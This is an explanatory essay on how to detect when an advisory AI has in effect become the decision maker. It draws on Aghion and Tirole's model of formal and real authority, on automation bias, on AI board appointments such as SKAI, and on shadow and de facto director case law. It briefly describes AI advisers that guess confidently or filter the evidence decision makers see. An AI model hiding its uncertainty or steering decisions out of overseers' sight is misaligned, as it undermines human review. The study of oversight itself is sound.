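# Detecting when an advisory AI has become the real decision maker

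## Advice, decision and the gap between formal and real authority

An advisory AI recommends what to do and leaves a person or a committee to decide. Lenders, hospitals, public agencies and, more recently, company boards use such systems, usually with the assurance that people remain in charge. But if people approve whatever the system recommends, they have authority only on paper, and the system in effect decides. An assessor can't tell from an organisation's rules whether this is happening, because the rules are the same either way. The difference matters for accountability, which normally follows whoever decides, and for safety, since many organisations count on human review to catch a system's mistakes.

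A hypothetical lender uses an AI system to read each loan application and recommend whether to grant or refuse the loan. A committee of four must approve every recommendation before it takes effect, and may substitute its own decision. In one quarter, the system makes 1,000 recommendations and the committee approves 980.

Very different committees could produce that figure. One reads every file and forms its own view, which nearly always matches the system's. Another checked several hundred files in the first year, found few mistakes, and now skims most recommendations so that it can spend its time on the largest loans. A third signs the list at the end of the meeting without opening it. All three committees record their decisions as "approved" in the minutes. If a software update caused the system to misread the income of self-employed applicants, the first committee would notice within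 days. The second would notice if it still sampled enough files, and the third would find out when the loans went bad.

### The Aghion and Tirole model

The economics paper *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) defines formal authority as the right to decide and real authority as effective control over decisions. In its examples, shareholders have limited control over their board, top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often rubber-stamp their divisions' projects. A superior can always reverse a subordinate's decision, but she will refrain if he is much better informed and their aims do not conflict too badly.

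In the model, a principal (the superior) and an agent (the subordinate) can carry out one of several projects or none. At the outset every project looks alike to both of them. The principal puts effort into finding out what the projects are worth. With probability E she learns everything about them, and otherwise she learns nothing. The agent learns everything with probability e. He then makes a proposal and she decides, which leaves three possible outcomes:

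- With probability E, the principal knows the payoffs and picks the project she prefers, whatever the agent proposes.
- With probability (1 − E)e, only the agent knows them. He proposes the project he prefers and she accepts it.
- With probability (1 − E)(1 − e), neither knows anything and nothing goes ahead.

Suppose a busy committee holds all the formal authority but fully understands only one case in ten (E = 0.1), while its adviser is well informed (e = 0.95). The committee's own choice prevails with probability 0.1, and the adviser's with probability 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. In the remaining 4.5% of cases, nobody proposes anything.

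Accepting unchecked proposals is the sensible policy here. The principal's preferred project is worth B to her, and she can expect a fraction α of B from the agent's preferred project. Aghion and Tirole call α the congruence between the two. Her expected payoff is EB + (1 − E)eαB, less the cost of her effort. With α = 0.8, that comes to 0.784B before costs, compared with 0.1B if she refused everything she had not investigated herself.

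The same algebra explains why principals tend to check less over time. A little more knowledge is worth (1 − αe)B to the principal. With α at 0.8, that value is 0.6B if the adviser is informed half the time, but only 0.24B if he is informed 95% of the time. The principal therefore checks a better-informed adviser less, and real authority shifts towards him without any change in the rules. Aghion and Tirole also identify overload and urgency as causes. A principal with many subordinates has less attention for each, and one who must decide quickly investigates briefly or not at all. They mention company directors who wait for the annual report before getting involved, and who by then can usually only approve it.

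The model also explains why the lender's 980 approvals are little evidence of who really decides. In a special case that Aghion and Tirole describe, α is the probability that principal and agent prefer the same project. The principal then overrules a proposal only when she has investigated and disagrees, which happens in a share E(1 − α) of proposals. A committee that investigates a tenth of its cases, with α at 0.8, overrules 0.1 × 0.2, or 2%, of proposals. So does a committee that investigates every case and has an adviser who shares its preference 98% of the time. Either committee would overrule 20 proposals in 1,000. An approval can also conceal a disagreement, because a superior may knowingly let a minor matter pass to preserve her subordinates' initiative. Aghion and Tirole distinguish this from rubber-stamping.

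Several of the model's assumptions may not hold when the agent is software. In the model, learning is all or nothing, but a reviewer who skims a file learns something. The two parties also learn independently, which is not the case if the committee and the system rely on the same forged payslip. An informed agent makes no mistakes in the model, so the principal worries only that his aims differ from hers. For an AI system, α has to stand loosely for everything that makes a recommendation worse than the committee's own considered choice, including error. The model also predicts that the agent works harder when he expects fewer reversals, which has no obvious counterpart in software but may apply to the company that supplies it.

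The most important assumption is that an agent who has learned nothing admits it and recommends doing nothing, because a blind guess could turn out badly. Many AI systems, however, return a recommendation in every case. In *Corporate Responsibility and Directors’ Duties in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Andrew Bell, the Chief Justice of New South Wales, lists "seductive self-confidence" and hallucination, the fluent production of false statements, among the known limitations of AI. If the committee cannot tell a well-founded recommendation from a guess, it accepts both, and the system's output prevails in a share 1 − E of cases, which is 0.9 in the example rather than 0.855.

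Aghion and Tirole note, however, that an uninformed principal's formal authority is wholly ineffective in their model only because of the payoffs they chose. If one of the plausible projects would do real damage, a principal who knows nothing can still withhold approval until the agent produces evidence that rules that project out. The lender's committee could likewise refuse to sign any recommendation that arrives without a verified income document. It would still not know whether the loan was a good one, but it would be making some use of its formal authority.

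Aghion and Tirole suggest measuring real authority by using questionnaires, looking at whom the decisions benefit, and counting how often superiors overrule their agents. They warn that the count needs correcting for self-censorship, since agents do not make proposals they expect to be refused. AI systems raise a similar difficulty. If a developer trains a system on a committee's past decisions, the committee will seldom reject the system's recommendations, and the low number of reversals will partly reflect the committee's own earlier judgment.

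### Automation bias

The principal in the model knows that she has not investigated, and she accepts the proposal because that is her best option. People who work with machines do not always reason this way. Some show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. For example, a member of the lender's committee might sign even though the payslips on the table put the applicant's income at half the figure the system used. Unlike automation bias, reasonable deference rests on some evidence of the system's reliability and decreases when that evidence worsens.

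Zheng, Pan and Lan (2026) argue in *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* that a person's approval is substantive only if they can inspect the relevant evidence and objections, ask for further checks, and have real power to override or escalate the recommendation. Without those powers, the approval risks becoming a formality, particularly under automation bias, and the approver may take the blame for outcomes they could not control. They add that explanations and confidence scores are not enough by themselves, because they have not reliably improved the joint performance of people and AI. However, these conditions cover only what an approver is able to do, and a committee can have all of these powers without using them.

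Senior managers seem inclined to trust AI advice. *The rise of AI board members* (Bana and Julka, 2026), an article for the International Bar Association, cites a study by the software company SAP in which about 74% of executives reported more confidence in business advice from AI than in advice from colleagues or friends. SAP sells business software, and its finding concerns the executives' attitudes, not what they do when the advice is wrong. However, the article also describes an experiment at the Austrian company Giesswein, in which researchers brought AI into executive meetings. They found that it could prompt managers to consider alternatives and slow down to reflect, provided that they engaged with it actively. An AI adviser with considerable influence may therefore lead a group to deliberate more than it did before.

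### The legal version of the problem

Courts dealt with the human form of this problem long before AI advisers existed. A de jure director is validly appointed by the company. A shadow director is someone whose directions or instructions the company's directors are accustomed to follow, and a de facto director acts as a director without a valid appointment. Both doctrines let a court impose duties on someone who holds power without the title. Bell quotes an English judgment that says the purpose of the shadow-director rule is to identify those, other than professional advisers, with "real influence in the corporate ...". This is close to what Aghion and Tirole mean by real authority, and they suggest using court findings as evidence of who holds it. An AI system is not a legal person, so the doctrines do not apply to it directly, but the questions courts ask about habit, influence and function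 are also useful for examining an organisation that says its AI only advises.

### AI advisers beside boards

Some organisations have announced AI systems as board members or board advisers. These announcements establish the systems' titles, but there is much less evidence of how the directors then used the systems.

The first well-known case was in May 2014, when Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong venture capital firm, named an algorithm called VITAL to its board to help assess life-science investments. Accounts of its powers conflict. Bana and Julka write that it earned voting rights on investment decisions, and the news agency Fergana reports the same. Bell, relying on the legal scholar Florian Möslein, describes VITAL as an observer with no vote and not artificially intelligent in today's sense. Bell's version is safer to follow because it separates the firm's publicity from the system's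 legal position.

Two later appointments also carried no vote. In February 2024 International Holding Company, an Abu Dhabi conglomerate, introduced Aiden Insight, which the technology company G42 developed with Microsoft. In *A New Governance Paradigm is Necessary for AI-Powered Boards*, Kole (2024) called it the first AI board member in the Middle East, but the company called it a board observer. On 30 May 2024 the Real Estate Institute of New South Wales presented Alice Ing, a chatbot within ChatGPT, as an adviser to its board and credited it with an IQ of 155. Bell describes such examples as "perhaps hyperbolic or attention seeking", and the IQ claim does read like advertising.

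Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, has gone further. In *First in the Region* (2025), an announcement of 2 October, it presented a system named SKAI as an independent board member with voting rights. Later documents support this. *Board of Directors and its Committees*, part of the fund's annual report, dates SKAI's election to 26 September 2025 and reports that it took part in six of seven board meetings by the end of that year. A stock exchange notice, KASE's *Composition of SWF Samruk-Kazyna's Board of Directors changed* (2026), puts the board at eight members in May 2026. The membership list in the annual report matches that total only if SKAI is counted.

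SKAI's seat is more than a publicity announcement, but attendance figures cannot show whether its vote has ever changed a decision. The media analyst Vyacheslav Polovinko told Fergana that the system has a single vote, that people write its prompts, and that outsiders will never learn how they frame them. IT specialists consulted by Fergana dismissed the appointment as a publicity stunt. The fund itself says its board uses AI to process information, analyse data and prepare recommendations, which is ordinary advisory work. If SKAI has real authority, it more probably comes from human directors adopting those recommendations unchecked than from its one vote in eight. BasisPoint Insight's *Can a Machine Fulfil a Director's Fiduciary Duty* reports that another sovereign fund, Mubadala of Abu Dhabi, made a system called MAIA a member of its investment committee in early 2026, though committee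 members do not always have a vote.

The clearest account of practical use concerns an AI tool that has no board seat. In April 2026 Lloyds Banking Group announced that it had deployed a tool from the British firm Board Intelligence in its boardroom. According to Bell, Lloyds uses it mainly to help executives prepare for meetings, and may also use it to review confidential material, check for bias in decisions and assess the performance of executives and staff. The bank calls this a trial. Diligent, whose software many listed companies use to run their boards, has begun marketing an "AI Board Member" that analyses board papers and flags risks before and during meetings.

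Tools like these may matter more to an assessor than the appointments that made the news. Zheng and colleagues point out that whoever controls which evidence and alternatives reach the decision maker can shape the decision without any right to approve it. A director who reads a tool's summary instead of a long board paper relies on the tool not to leave out anything important, yet the minutes will still record the decision as the board's.

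## When following instructions becomes a habit: the shadow-director test

A court can look for a shadow director behind a decision even if the minutes record it as the board's. British law has provided for such people since 1917, when the government feared that foreigners might secretly control companies through dummy directors. According to Moore's *Obligations in the Shade*, Parliament responded by extending the rules on disclosing directors to whoever was instructing them. The definition has barely changed since, although the term "shadow director" dates only from 1980.

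The consequences are now much heavier. *Shadow directors a wider definition* (CMS Law-Now, 2000) explained that a shadow director may have to contribute personally to the assets of an insolvent company, and that a court may disqualify him or her from acting as a director. Judges have disagreed about whether shadow directors also owe the company fiduciary duties (duties of loyalty). In *Ultraframe v Fielding* (2005), Mr Justice Lewison thought that indirect influence would not usually be enough to create them. In *Vivendi v Richards* (2013), Mr Justice Newey considered this too lenient and held that a shadow director normally owes a duty of good faith, at least in relation to the instructions he gives. Since 2015, directors' general duties have applied to shadow directors as far as they are capable of applying, but *Duties owed by shadow directors* (Witney, 2016) argues that this change left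 the law far from clear.

### The wording of section 251

Section 251 of the Companies Act 2006, part of *Part 10 A company's directors*, defines a shadow director as a person "in accordance with whose directions or instructions" the company's directors "are accustomed to act". Nearly every phrase has needed interpretation:

- "A person" can be a company, so a bank, a customer or a parent company may qualify.
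- "Directions or instructions" covers more than orders. The Court of Appeal has accepted that advice can qualify.
- "The directors" means the board as a body that makes decisions. Control of one director among several is too little.
- "Accustomed to act" requires habitual compliance. Witney points out that it is not enough for a board to follow instructions once, or even occasionally.
- "In accordance with" connects the instruction to the action. If a board had already resolved to close a factory when an investor told it to do so, the closure is poor evidence that it obeys the investor.

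A person does not become a shadow director "by reason only" that the directors act on advice he or she gives in a professional capacity. Parliament added this exception in 1928. Without it, a company's solicitor or accountant would risk becoming a shadow director whenever the board took their advice. The word "only" limits the protection. A solicitor is safe if the board always follows her legal advice, but not if she also tells the directors which suppliers to pay and they habitually obey. The exception also doesn't protect someone who advises outside any profession, such as a retired founder who still telephones the chair every week.

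More recent exceptions cover people exercising a statutory function, such as regulators, and government ministers giving guidance or advice. Parent companies have a partial exemption, presumably because subsidiaries normally obey their parents. A subsidiary's habitual compliance does not by itself make its parent a shadow director under the rules on general duties, transactions needing members' approval, or contracts with a sole member who is also a director.

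Australia's Corporations Act 2001 has a similar test, but the directors must be accustomed to act in accordance with the person's "instructions or wishes". A founder who tells the board she would hate to see a factory close has expressed a wish without giving an instruction. The Australian exceptions are also broader. As Shand (2011) explains in *Spotlight on the Shadows*, they protect professional advisers and people who give advice as part of a business relationship with the company or its directors. A bank or supplier in Australia can therefore claim a protection that section 251 does not offer.

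### Influence without command: Deverell

The leading English case is *Secretary of State for Trade and Industry v Deverill and another* (2000), which lawyers usually spell *Deverell*. It concerned the disqualification of John Deverell and Peter Hopkins as shadow directors. The trial judge had applied a demanding test, looking for a board that does what the outsider tells it and "exercises no or at least no substantial independent judgement" (quoted in Vistra's *The Deverell case*). The Court of Appeal rejected this test, and Lord Justice Morritt set out a series of propositions in its place.

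Bell explains the purpose of the rule by quoting the phrase "real influence" from Morritt's propositions. Morritt added that this influence need not cover everything the company does. CMS Law-Now read him as requiring influence over matters essential to corporate governance, such as finance, but his proposition on this point contains no such condition.

A court decides objectively, on all the evidence, whether an outsider's communications to a board were directions. If his contract describes him as a consultant who may only make suggestions, the court can take that into account, but the description is not decisive. Morritt did not think it necessary to prove that either side expected the board to comply. In most cases, it would be enough "to prove the communication and its consequence". An investigator can therefore compare each message from the outsider with what the board did next, without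 first establishing what anyone intended.

Morritt gave two reasons why advice can count as a direction. First, the exception for professional advice seems to imply that other advice can count, since there would otherwise be little need for the exception. Second, advice, directions and instructions share a feature he called "guidance".

Directors do not have to surrender their judgment either. Proof that they took a subservient role would be enough, but Morritt thought requiring it would add a condition that is not in the Act. He distrusted words such as "puppet" and "cat's paw" because they imply more control than the definition requires. An owner who lives abroad and openly tells a local board what to do may be a shadow director, since the definition does not require secrecy.

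If the directors usually took the outsider's advice, it is irrelevant that they used their own discretion when he gave none. A board that settles 80 matters without his advice and follows it on the other 20 is still accustomed to following him, although he influences only a fifth of its decisions. Once the habit is clear, nobody has to show that the board's compliance was "mechanical rather than considered", so a board could discuss every piece of advice at length and still have a shadow director.

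Moore thinks the court in *Deverell* gave too little weight to the words "accustomed to act". Earlier judges had looked for control of the board, and in *Re Hydrodam* (1994) Mr Justice Millett had described a board that exercised no judgment of its own. Later judges, including Lewison in *Ultraframe*, returned to the idea of control. English law thus defines influence broadly but is stricter about how much of the board it must reach.

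Mr Justice Morgan had to apply both in the High Court case *Instant Access Properties Limited v Rosser* (2018). Instant Access Properties earned commission on sales of investment properties. One director, Maria Gifford, was an accountant with no real business experience, and for most of the period the other was a company acting as a nominee. The liquidators alleged that Bradley Rosser and an associate had been giving the orders.

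The man behind the nominee company testified that it acted on the two men's instructions. The chief operating officer accepted under cross-examination that Rosser was "effectively CEO" and that everyone did what he said. A note on Gifford's computer recorded that Rosser had the final say on all contracts. Morgan treated the note with caution, because those who remained at the company had reason to blame Rosser for its difficulties, but other documents and witnesses supported many of its points. Rosser's attendance at board meetings was more ambiguous evidence, since an outsider can report to a board without directing it.

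Although Gifford had sometimes refused to go along with the two men, Morgan found that she was accustomed to act on their directions, and that both were shadow directors for at least part of the company's activities. They were not de facto directors, because the appointed directors did the board's work for them. He added that when someone challenges a particular transaction, the court must ask whether the outsider gave instructions about that transaction and whether the directors acted on them. The history of the relationship helps answer those questions but doesn't settle them.

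### Which directors must comply, and from when

When a board has only one director, an outsider can become a shadow director by controlling that person. Solicitors Journal's *Cavendish IP Solutions v On and On Consultants* describes such a finding against a man who ran a company behind a nominal director "who did as he was told". For larger boards, Witney cites *Re Unisoft Group Ltd (No 3)* (1994) as authority that controlling one director, or even several, is not enough. In *Lord v Sinai Securities Ltd and others* (2004), Mr Justice Hart required that all the directors, "or at least a consistent majority of them", be in the habit of following the outsider's instructions.

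Lewison adopted a similar rule in *Ultraframe*, referring to a "governing majority" of the board. He was concerned that an inactive director, who never follows instructions because he never does anything, could prevent a finding against whoever really controlled the company, which would defeat the purpose of the law. On a board of five, an outsider whom three directors habitually obey can therefore be a shadow director, even if a fourth never attends and the fifth always objects. An outsider who controls only two of the five is not a shadow director unless those two can determine the board's decisions.

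The government considered relaxing this rule. In a 2013–14 consultation on company transparency, some respondents suggested that control of a single director should be enough. They acknowledged that the change might interfere with joint ventures and private equity, where investors often have their own director on the board, and the government dropped the idea. It proposed instead that courts be able to disqualify anyone who had instructed a disqualified director in the conduct that led to the disqualification. Witney, who had helped the private equity industry's trade association respond to the consultations, concludes that it is quite hard to become a shadow director and that well-advised outsiders rarely will.

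A habit also takes time to form. Lewison decided that, for the purpose of invalidating transactions, a person becomes a shadow director only once the board has become accustomed to complying, rather than from the first instruction. Transactions the company entered into before then are not affected. Suppose an investor starts issuing instructions in January. The directors argue over each one until May, and from June they carry them out without argument. A contract they approved in March is not affected, even if it was exactly what the investor wanted. Lewison did not say how many instances make a habit, so the date has to come from evidence of how the directors behaved.

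### Instruction or bargain: Buzzle

The Australian case of *Buzzle v Apple* is mainly about why a board complies. In 2000 six retailers of Apple products merged to form Buzzle. Apple held a charge over the retailers' assets, so the merger needed its consent, and it set conditions. William Fry's *Shadow Directors* (2012) reports that Buzzle was insolvent by November but kept trading. The Law Society of Scotland's *Lenders in the shade* reports that it ran up another A$18 million of debt. Apple appointed receivers in March 2001. Buzzle's liquidators later sued Apple and its finance director, arguing that both were shadow directors and so liable for the company's insolvent trading. Buzzle's directors had felt they had "absolutely no choice" but to agree to Apple's terms.

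At the trial in 2010, Mr Justice White went through Apple's demands one by one. Apple had set conditions on which non-Apple products Buzzle could sell and who could take part in the merger. White saw these as negotiating terms that Buzzle's directors were free to decline. Apple had demanded payment of its debts, as any creditor may. It had also demanded financial reports and information about debt collection, which it had a contractual right to receive and which Buzzle had been trying to produce anyway.

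The rest of the evidence looked worse for Apple. Its finance director had an office at Buzzle's premises and personally drove some matters forward, and Apple helped to interview and approve Buzzle's financial controller. White answered that the finance director had dealt mainly with Buzzle's executives, and that the board had not considered the appointment of accounting staff. Employees carried out Apple's recommendations, but that did not show that the directors were accustomed to obey. Shand summarises White's two requirements: the outsider's instructions or wishes must cause the directors to act, and at least a governing majority of the directors must habitually follow them.

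White's focus on directors leaves a large gap. If an outsider guides the executives, and the board approves what the executives propose, the outsider may have a lot of real authority, in Aghion and Tirole's sense, without being a shadow director.

The New South Wales Court of Appeal dismissed the liquidators' appeal in 2011. Justice Young gave the judgment on this issue and the other two judges agreed, according to Lavan's *The dangers of lurking in the shadows*. Bright Law's *Buzzle shadow director appeal dismissed* quotes his five propositions:

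1. A person whose advice the board generally heeds is not necessarily a shadow director.
2. A bank or other party with a genuine interest of its own does not become one merely because the board tends to take its advice to avoid its "wrath".
3. The vital factor is "the potentiality to control". It matters little if the outsider leaves some areas alone or if the board occasionally disregards the advice.
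4. There must be "something more" than a position of control. The facts as a whole must show that the outsider put the power into practice.
5. If the board is split, it is enough that the influence controls "the real decision makers".

A lender illustrates the third and fourth of these. As soon as it can demand repayment and appoint a receiver, it has the potential to control a struggling borrower. HopgoodGanim's *Are you a shadow director?* explains that such a lender may say it will hold off only if the company sells certain assets. The directors still decide whether to accept that bargain. The "something more" would be evidence that they had left the company's decisions to the lender.

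The Court of Appeal also explained when an outsider's instructions or wishes cause a board to act. In a passage quoted in Mondaq's *Not buzzing at shadows* (2011), it asked whether the board treated them "as themselves being a sufficient reason so to act" or made its own decision and considered them as one factor. Directors who conclude that compliance is in the company's best interests have made the decision themselves. Buzzle's directors met Apple's conditions because they wanted the merger and could not otherwise have it.

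Suppose an outsider tells two boards to sell a warehouse, and both vote to do so. The first board agrees because the outsider asked. The second compares the price with the cost of renting, considers the risk of offending the outsider, and decides the sale is worthwhile. The correspondence and the result are the same, but under the reasoning in *Buzzle*, only the first board has followed an instruction.

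### How far the two cases conflict

The courts in the two countries agree that an outsider can be a shadow director even if he influences only part of the business, the directors occasionally refuse his instructions, and they keep some discretion. HopgoodGanim notes the last point about *Buzzle*, although summaries of the case often give the impression that only a wholly passive board would qualify.

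The disagreement concerns a board that thinks about each piece of advice, finds it convincing and follows it almost every time. Suppose an outsider with no professional protection has made 50 recommendations over two years, and a governing majority of the directors has followed 48. The likely answers depend on why they did so:

| Why the board complied | Under *Deverell* | Under *Buzzle* |
|---|---|---|
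| It approved whatever he sent | Shadow director | Shadow director |
| It discussed his advice but treated his word as decisive | Shadow director | Shadow director |
| It weighed his advice and was nearly always persuaded | Possibly a shadow director | Not a shadow director |
| It needed his money or consent and accepted his terms | Probably not, because of *Ultraframe* | Not a shadow director |

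The statutes account for little of the difference in the third row. The Australian wording, "instructions or wishes", is wider than "directions or instructions", so it ought to cover more outsiders. The Australian exception for business relationships narrows the definition and would suit a company in Apple's position. But the courts reportedly found for Apple because it was bargaining and because its wishes did not, in the necessary sense, cause the board to act. That reasoning would apply equally to an outsider who could not use the exception.

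The cases' different purposes do little to settle the question. *Deverell* was about disqualification, and Morritt relied on the need to protect the public when he refused to read the definition strictly. The liquidators in *Buzzle* wanted Apple to pay for the company's losses, and a court may be more careful about imposing that liability on a creditor. However, Morritt pointed out that the same definition appears in other legislation, and Moore notes that the English case law applies to disqualification, insolvency and company law.

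The facts explain more. Apple had goods, security and contractual rights to protect, and its interests were openly different from Buzzle's. English judges also allow for this. In a passage that the High Court of Justice quoted in *Instant Access*, Lewison held that a lender may impose conditions without running the company, even if the directors "have little practical choice" about accepting them. He took the same view of powerful customers and suppliers. Apple would therefore probably have won in England as well. Australian courts do find against outsiders whose role goes beyond bargaining. Jones Day's *Federal Court of Australia Finds Liquidator's Breach of Duty Claim Against Directors* (2019) describes a case in which the court treated Outback's directors as directors of another company, Termite, because the "locus of decision-making" for Termite lay with Outback's board.

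The remaining case is an adviser who has no threat to make and no contract to negotiate, and who influences the directors only because they trust the advice. A narrow reading of *Deverell* would exclude this adviser. Morritt spoke of a communication and its "consequence", which implies some causal link, and by "considered" compliance he may have meant a board that thinks before obeying but would obey anyway. On that reading the two courts hardly differ. But Morritt also refused to make the surrender of discretion a condition, and his words are wide enough to include directors who are honestly persuaded. The narrow reading is more sensible, because otherwise a good adviser without a professional qualification would become a shadow director simply by being right, but *Deverell* does not clearly require it.

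The choice between the two approaches affects what an investigator has to prove. Under *Deverell*, the outsider's messages and the board's subsequent actions may be enough. Under *Buzzle*, the investigator also needs the directors' reasons, and directors who fear a claim have an incentive to record good ones. White suggested that a clear statement that the outsider attends only as an observer or adviser might help to show that he is not a shadow director, provided nobody's conduct contradicts it. A minute recording that the board "carefully considered" a recommendation should likewise be checked against what the directors did. It is stronger evidence if they asked for figures the outsider had not supplied, or changed their minds when the figures arrived.

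## Acting as a director without the title: the de facto director test

Some outsiders do the board's work themselves instead of instructing the board. To decide whether such a person is a de facto director, a court looks at what he did and his position among the people who made the company's decisions. Unlike the shadow-director test, this test does not require that the directors habitually follow his instructions. Suppose a finance manager who has never joined the board decides which businesses the company will buy and when it will stop trading. He may be a de facto director even if the appointed directors argue with him every week.

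A person can be a director without the title under the Companies Act 2006, which defines a director to include "any person occupying the position of director, by whatever name called". Whether someone is classed as a de facto director or a shadow director can decide a case, because section 212 of the Insolvency Act 1986 lets a liquidator recover misapplied money from a de facto director but not from a shadow director.

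### From faulty appointments to real functions

For almost 150 years, English courts used the term "de facto director" only for people whose appointment was defective or had ended. Lord Collins recounts this history in the UK Supreme Court's *Holland v The Commissioners for Her Majesty's Revenue and Customs* (2010). In an 1880 case, for example, two men had acted as directors without owning the hundred shares they needed to qualify. This changed with *Re Lo-Line Electric Motors* (1988), in which a production manager had taken over a company after its only remaining director absconded to the United States. The judge held that the manager's conduct counted for the purposes of disqualification although nobody had appointed him as a director.

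Once courts stopped requiring a faulty appointment, they had to decide what acting as a director meant. In *Re Hydrodam* (1994), the insolvent company's only directors were two Channel Islands companies. The liquidator sued 14 defendants for wrongful trading, including two directors of Eagle Trust, the parent company several levels up. Mr Justice Millett struck out the claim against those two because one had never acted as a director of Hydrodam, and the liquidator did not allege that the other had done anything in relation to its affairs.

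Millett held that a claimant must prove the person undertook functions "which could properly be discharged only by a director". Work that a manager below board level could do is not enough. He also thought that a de facto director claims to be a director, while a shadow director denies it and hides behind others, so the two categories would rarely if ever overlap. Later judges kept the functions requirement but abandoned most of the rest.

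Courts found it hard to say which functions belong only to directors. In *Re Richborough Furniture* (1996), a consultant who supplied computer and management services had negotiated with creditors and done some of a finance director's work. The judge held that the consultant was not a de facto director. The judge required clear evidence that he had directed the company alone or on an equal footing with its true directors, and gave him the benefit of the doubt where his acts fitted another role equally well.

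In *Secretary of State v Tjolle* (1998), Mr Justice Jacob asked whether the person was "part of the corporate governing structure". He declined to set a single test and considered the person's title, whether the company presented them as a director, whether they had proper information such as management accounts, and whether they had to make major decisions. The woman in that case had the courtesy title of deputy managing director but no real part in governing the company.

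The Court of Appeal approved this approach in *Re Kaytech International plc* (1999), another disqualification case. Lord Justice Robert Walker said that Jacob's factors did not all have to be present, and that the crucial issue was whether the person had "assumed the status and functions of a company director". He added that shadow and de facto directors both exercise "real influence" on a company's governance other than as professional advisers, and that this influence may be concealed, open or, as in *Kaytech*, a mixture. Courts now accept that one person can be both a shadow director and a de facto director.

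Unused power does not make someone a de facto director. In *Secretary of State v Hall* (2006), a man owned and controlled the company that served as another company's director, but he had taken no steps as a director himself. The judge rejected the argument that being able to act was enough.

### Holland: one man behind 42 companies

Michael Holland and his wife ran a business that handled tax and administration for contractors, mostly in information technology. In 1999 they set up a structure that grew to include 42 trading companies, each with about 50 contractors as employees and shareholders. Each company kept its annual profits below £300,000 to qualify for a lower rate of corporation tax. The sole director of all 42 was another company, Paycheck Directors. Holland and his wife were its directors, but only he was active.

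The plan failed because tax law treated Holland as controlling all the companies, so their profits counted together. The companies had been paying dividends after setting aside only enough for tax at the lower rate. On 18 August 2004 a senior barrister advised Holland that the companies would ultimately lose in court, but they kept paying dividends until October. They ended up about £3.5 million short of what they owed HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), their only creditor. HMRC argued that Holland was a de facto director and should pay personally.

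An investigator would have learned little from the companies' records about who decided. Staff entered figures from the contractors' timesheets into a computer, and accounting software calculated each dividend. The software then generated what purported to be the minutes of a directors' meeting, with a copy of Holland's signature. This document was the only authority for the payment. Lord Clarke, one of the two dissenting judges, thought each payment merely carried out Holland's earlier decision to keep paying dividends without reserving for the higher tax. On that view, the minutes recorded the payments but not the decision behind them.

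The trial judge held Holland liable for dividends paid from 23 August. The Court of Appeal reversed, and the UK Supreme Court dismissed HMRC's appeal by three to two. The judges agreed about what Holland had done. Lord Hope, in the majority, accepted that Holland was the decision maker but held that he had acted only as a director of Paycheck Directors. As long as a person's acts fall entirely within his duties to the corporate director, the law attributes them to that role. Lord Hope refused to ask whether Holland was the companies' "guiding spirit" or had real influence over them, because people who run a corporate director need to know in advance what they may do.

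Lord Collins added that, on HMRC's argument, every company with a sole corporate director would also have a de facto director, namely whoever made the corporate director's decisions, although the law at the time allowed such companies. Parliament had since required every company to have at least one human director, and he thought any further change should be left to Parliament. Lord Saville agreed, relying on the principle that a company is legally separate from the people who direct it.

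Lord Walker called the emphasis on Holland's formal role "the most arid formalism". He thought that a man who takes all the important decisions and sees that they are carried out is acting as a director, whatever other office he holds. He feared that the ruling would help cautious people use artificial structures to avoid responsibility. Clarke agreed that a person can act in two capacities at once. He imagined that Holland's wife had been the sole director of Paycheck Directors and had paid the dividends on her husband's instructions "without giving independent thought to the matter". Holland would then surely have been a de facto director of the trading companies, and Clarke could not see why Holland should be in a better position because he held the office himself.

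The dissenting judges describe more accurately who ran the companies. The majority's rule concerns legal attribution and is easier to apply in advance. A ruling that someone was not a de facto director is therefore poor evidence that he lacked real authority. Aghion and Tirole's suggestion of using court findings to measure real authority works better when the court finds that the outsider was a de facto director.

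### Smithton and the question of capacity

The same issue arose in *Smithton Ltd v Naggar* (2014), this time without a corporate director. Hobart Capital Markets, later renamed Smithton, was a joint venture between its managers and Dawnay Day International, which held just over half the votes. Guy Naggar chaired Dawnay Day and had connections with several of Hobart's major clients. Hobart sued him for losses on transactions with clients who came to it through him. Mayer Brown's *Appeal Court Guidance On De Facto Directors* (2014) reports that Naggar accepted that his acts were directorial but said he had done them in other capacities.

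The Court of Appeal upheld the trial judge's decision in Naggar's favour. The joint venture agreement specified who the directors would be, and he was not one of them. Lady Justice Arden found nothing in his conduct beyond what one would expect of a major client who also chaired the majority shareholder.

A later High Court judgment, *Aston Risk Management v Jones* (2023), quotes Arden's practical points in full. A court should generally start by working out how the company governs itself, because only then can it tell whether an act was a director's. It looks at what the person did rather than his job title, and his honest belief that he was not acting as a director is no defence. It considers his acts together and in context, although a single act might be enough in an exceptional case. His role need not cover the whole business, and his conduct before or after the period in question may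 help explain what he was doing during it.

Arden also distinguished deciding from approving. Someone whom the directors consult, or whose approval they seek, is not generally a director, because "he is not making the decision". Someone with a purely negative role, giving or receiving permission, is usually not a director either. She was writing about people who had not been appointed directors, and a validly appointed director remains one however little he does. But her distinction means that a signature of approval does not by itself show who decided.

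*Aston* shows how the argument about capacity can fail. Mr Jones was a director of a parent company but not of its subsidiary, which produced audiology reports. He said he had only been supervising the subsidiary as a member of the parent's board, and compared himself to Holland. The judge disagreed. The parent was not a director of the subsidiary, and Jones had led its weekly management meetings, negotiated with its main client and taken the lead in instructing insolvency advisers. He had often asked a fellow member of the parent's board to agree to his proposals, but the judge found that this colleague would "go along with more or less anything" Jones wanted, so the colleague's agreement did not turn Jones's decisions into those of a properly functioning board.

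### Missing records and untested witnesses

Many of the companies in these cases kept poor records. In the Court of Appeal's *Mumtaz Properties Ltd, Re* (2011), a family ran a property company so informally that it treated directorships as nominal titles. Zafar Ahmed, the founder's grandson, had never been appointed a director or called himself one. He dealt with local authorities and suppliers, used a company credit card for personal spending and had a director's loan account. Arden accepted that dealing with local authorities or the occasional supplier would not distinguish him from a manager. But she upheld the finding that he was a de facto director based on the evidence as a whole, calling him "one of the nerve centres from which the activities of the Company radiated".

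This image has proved useful for small companies. Corporate Law and Governance's *UK* (2022), a blog post on *Umbrella Care v Nisa*, reports that the judge said asking about the governance structure may help less than *Holland* implies.

The liquidator in *Mumtaz* could not produce the company's books because the family had not handed them over. Arden held that a judge may draw an inference against the side calling a witness if the missing records would probably have existed had the witness's account been true, and that side is responsible for their absence. This limits the benefit of the doubt in *Richborough*, since people cannot create the doubt by withholding documents.

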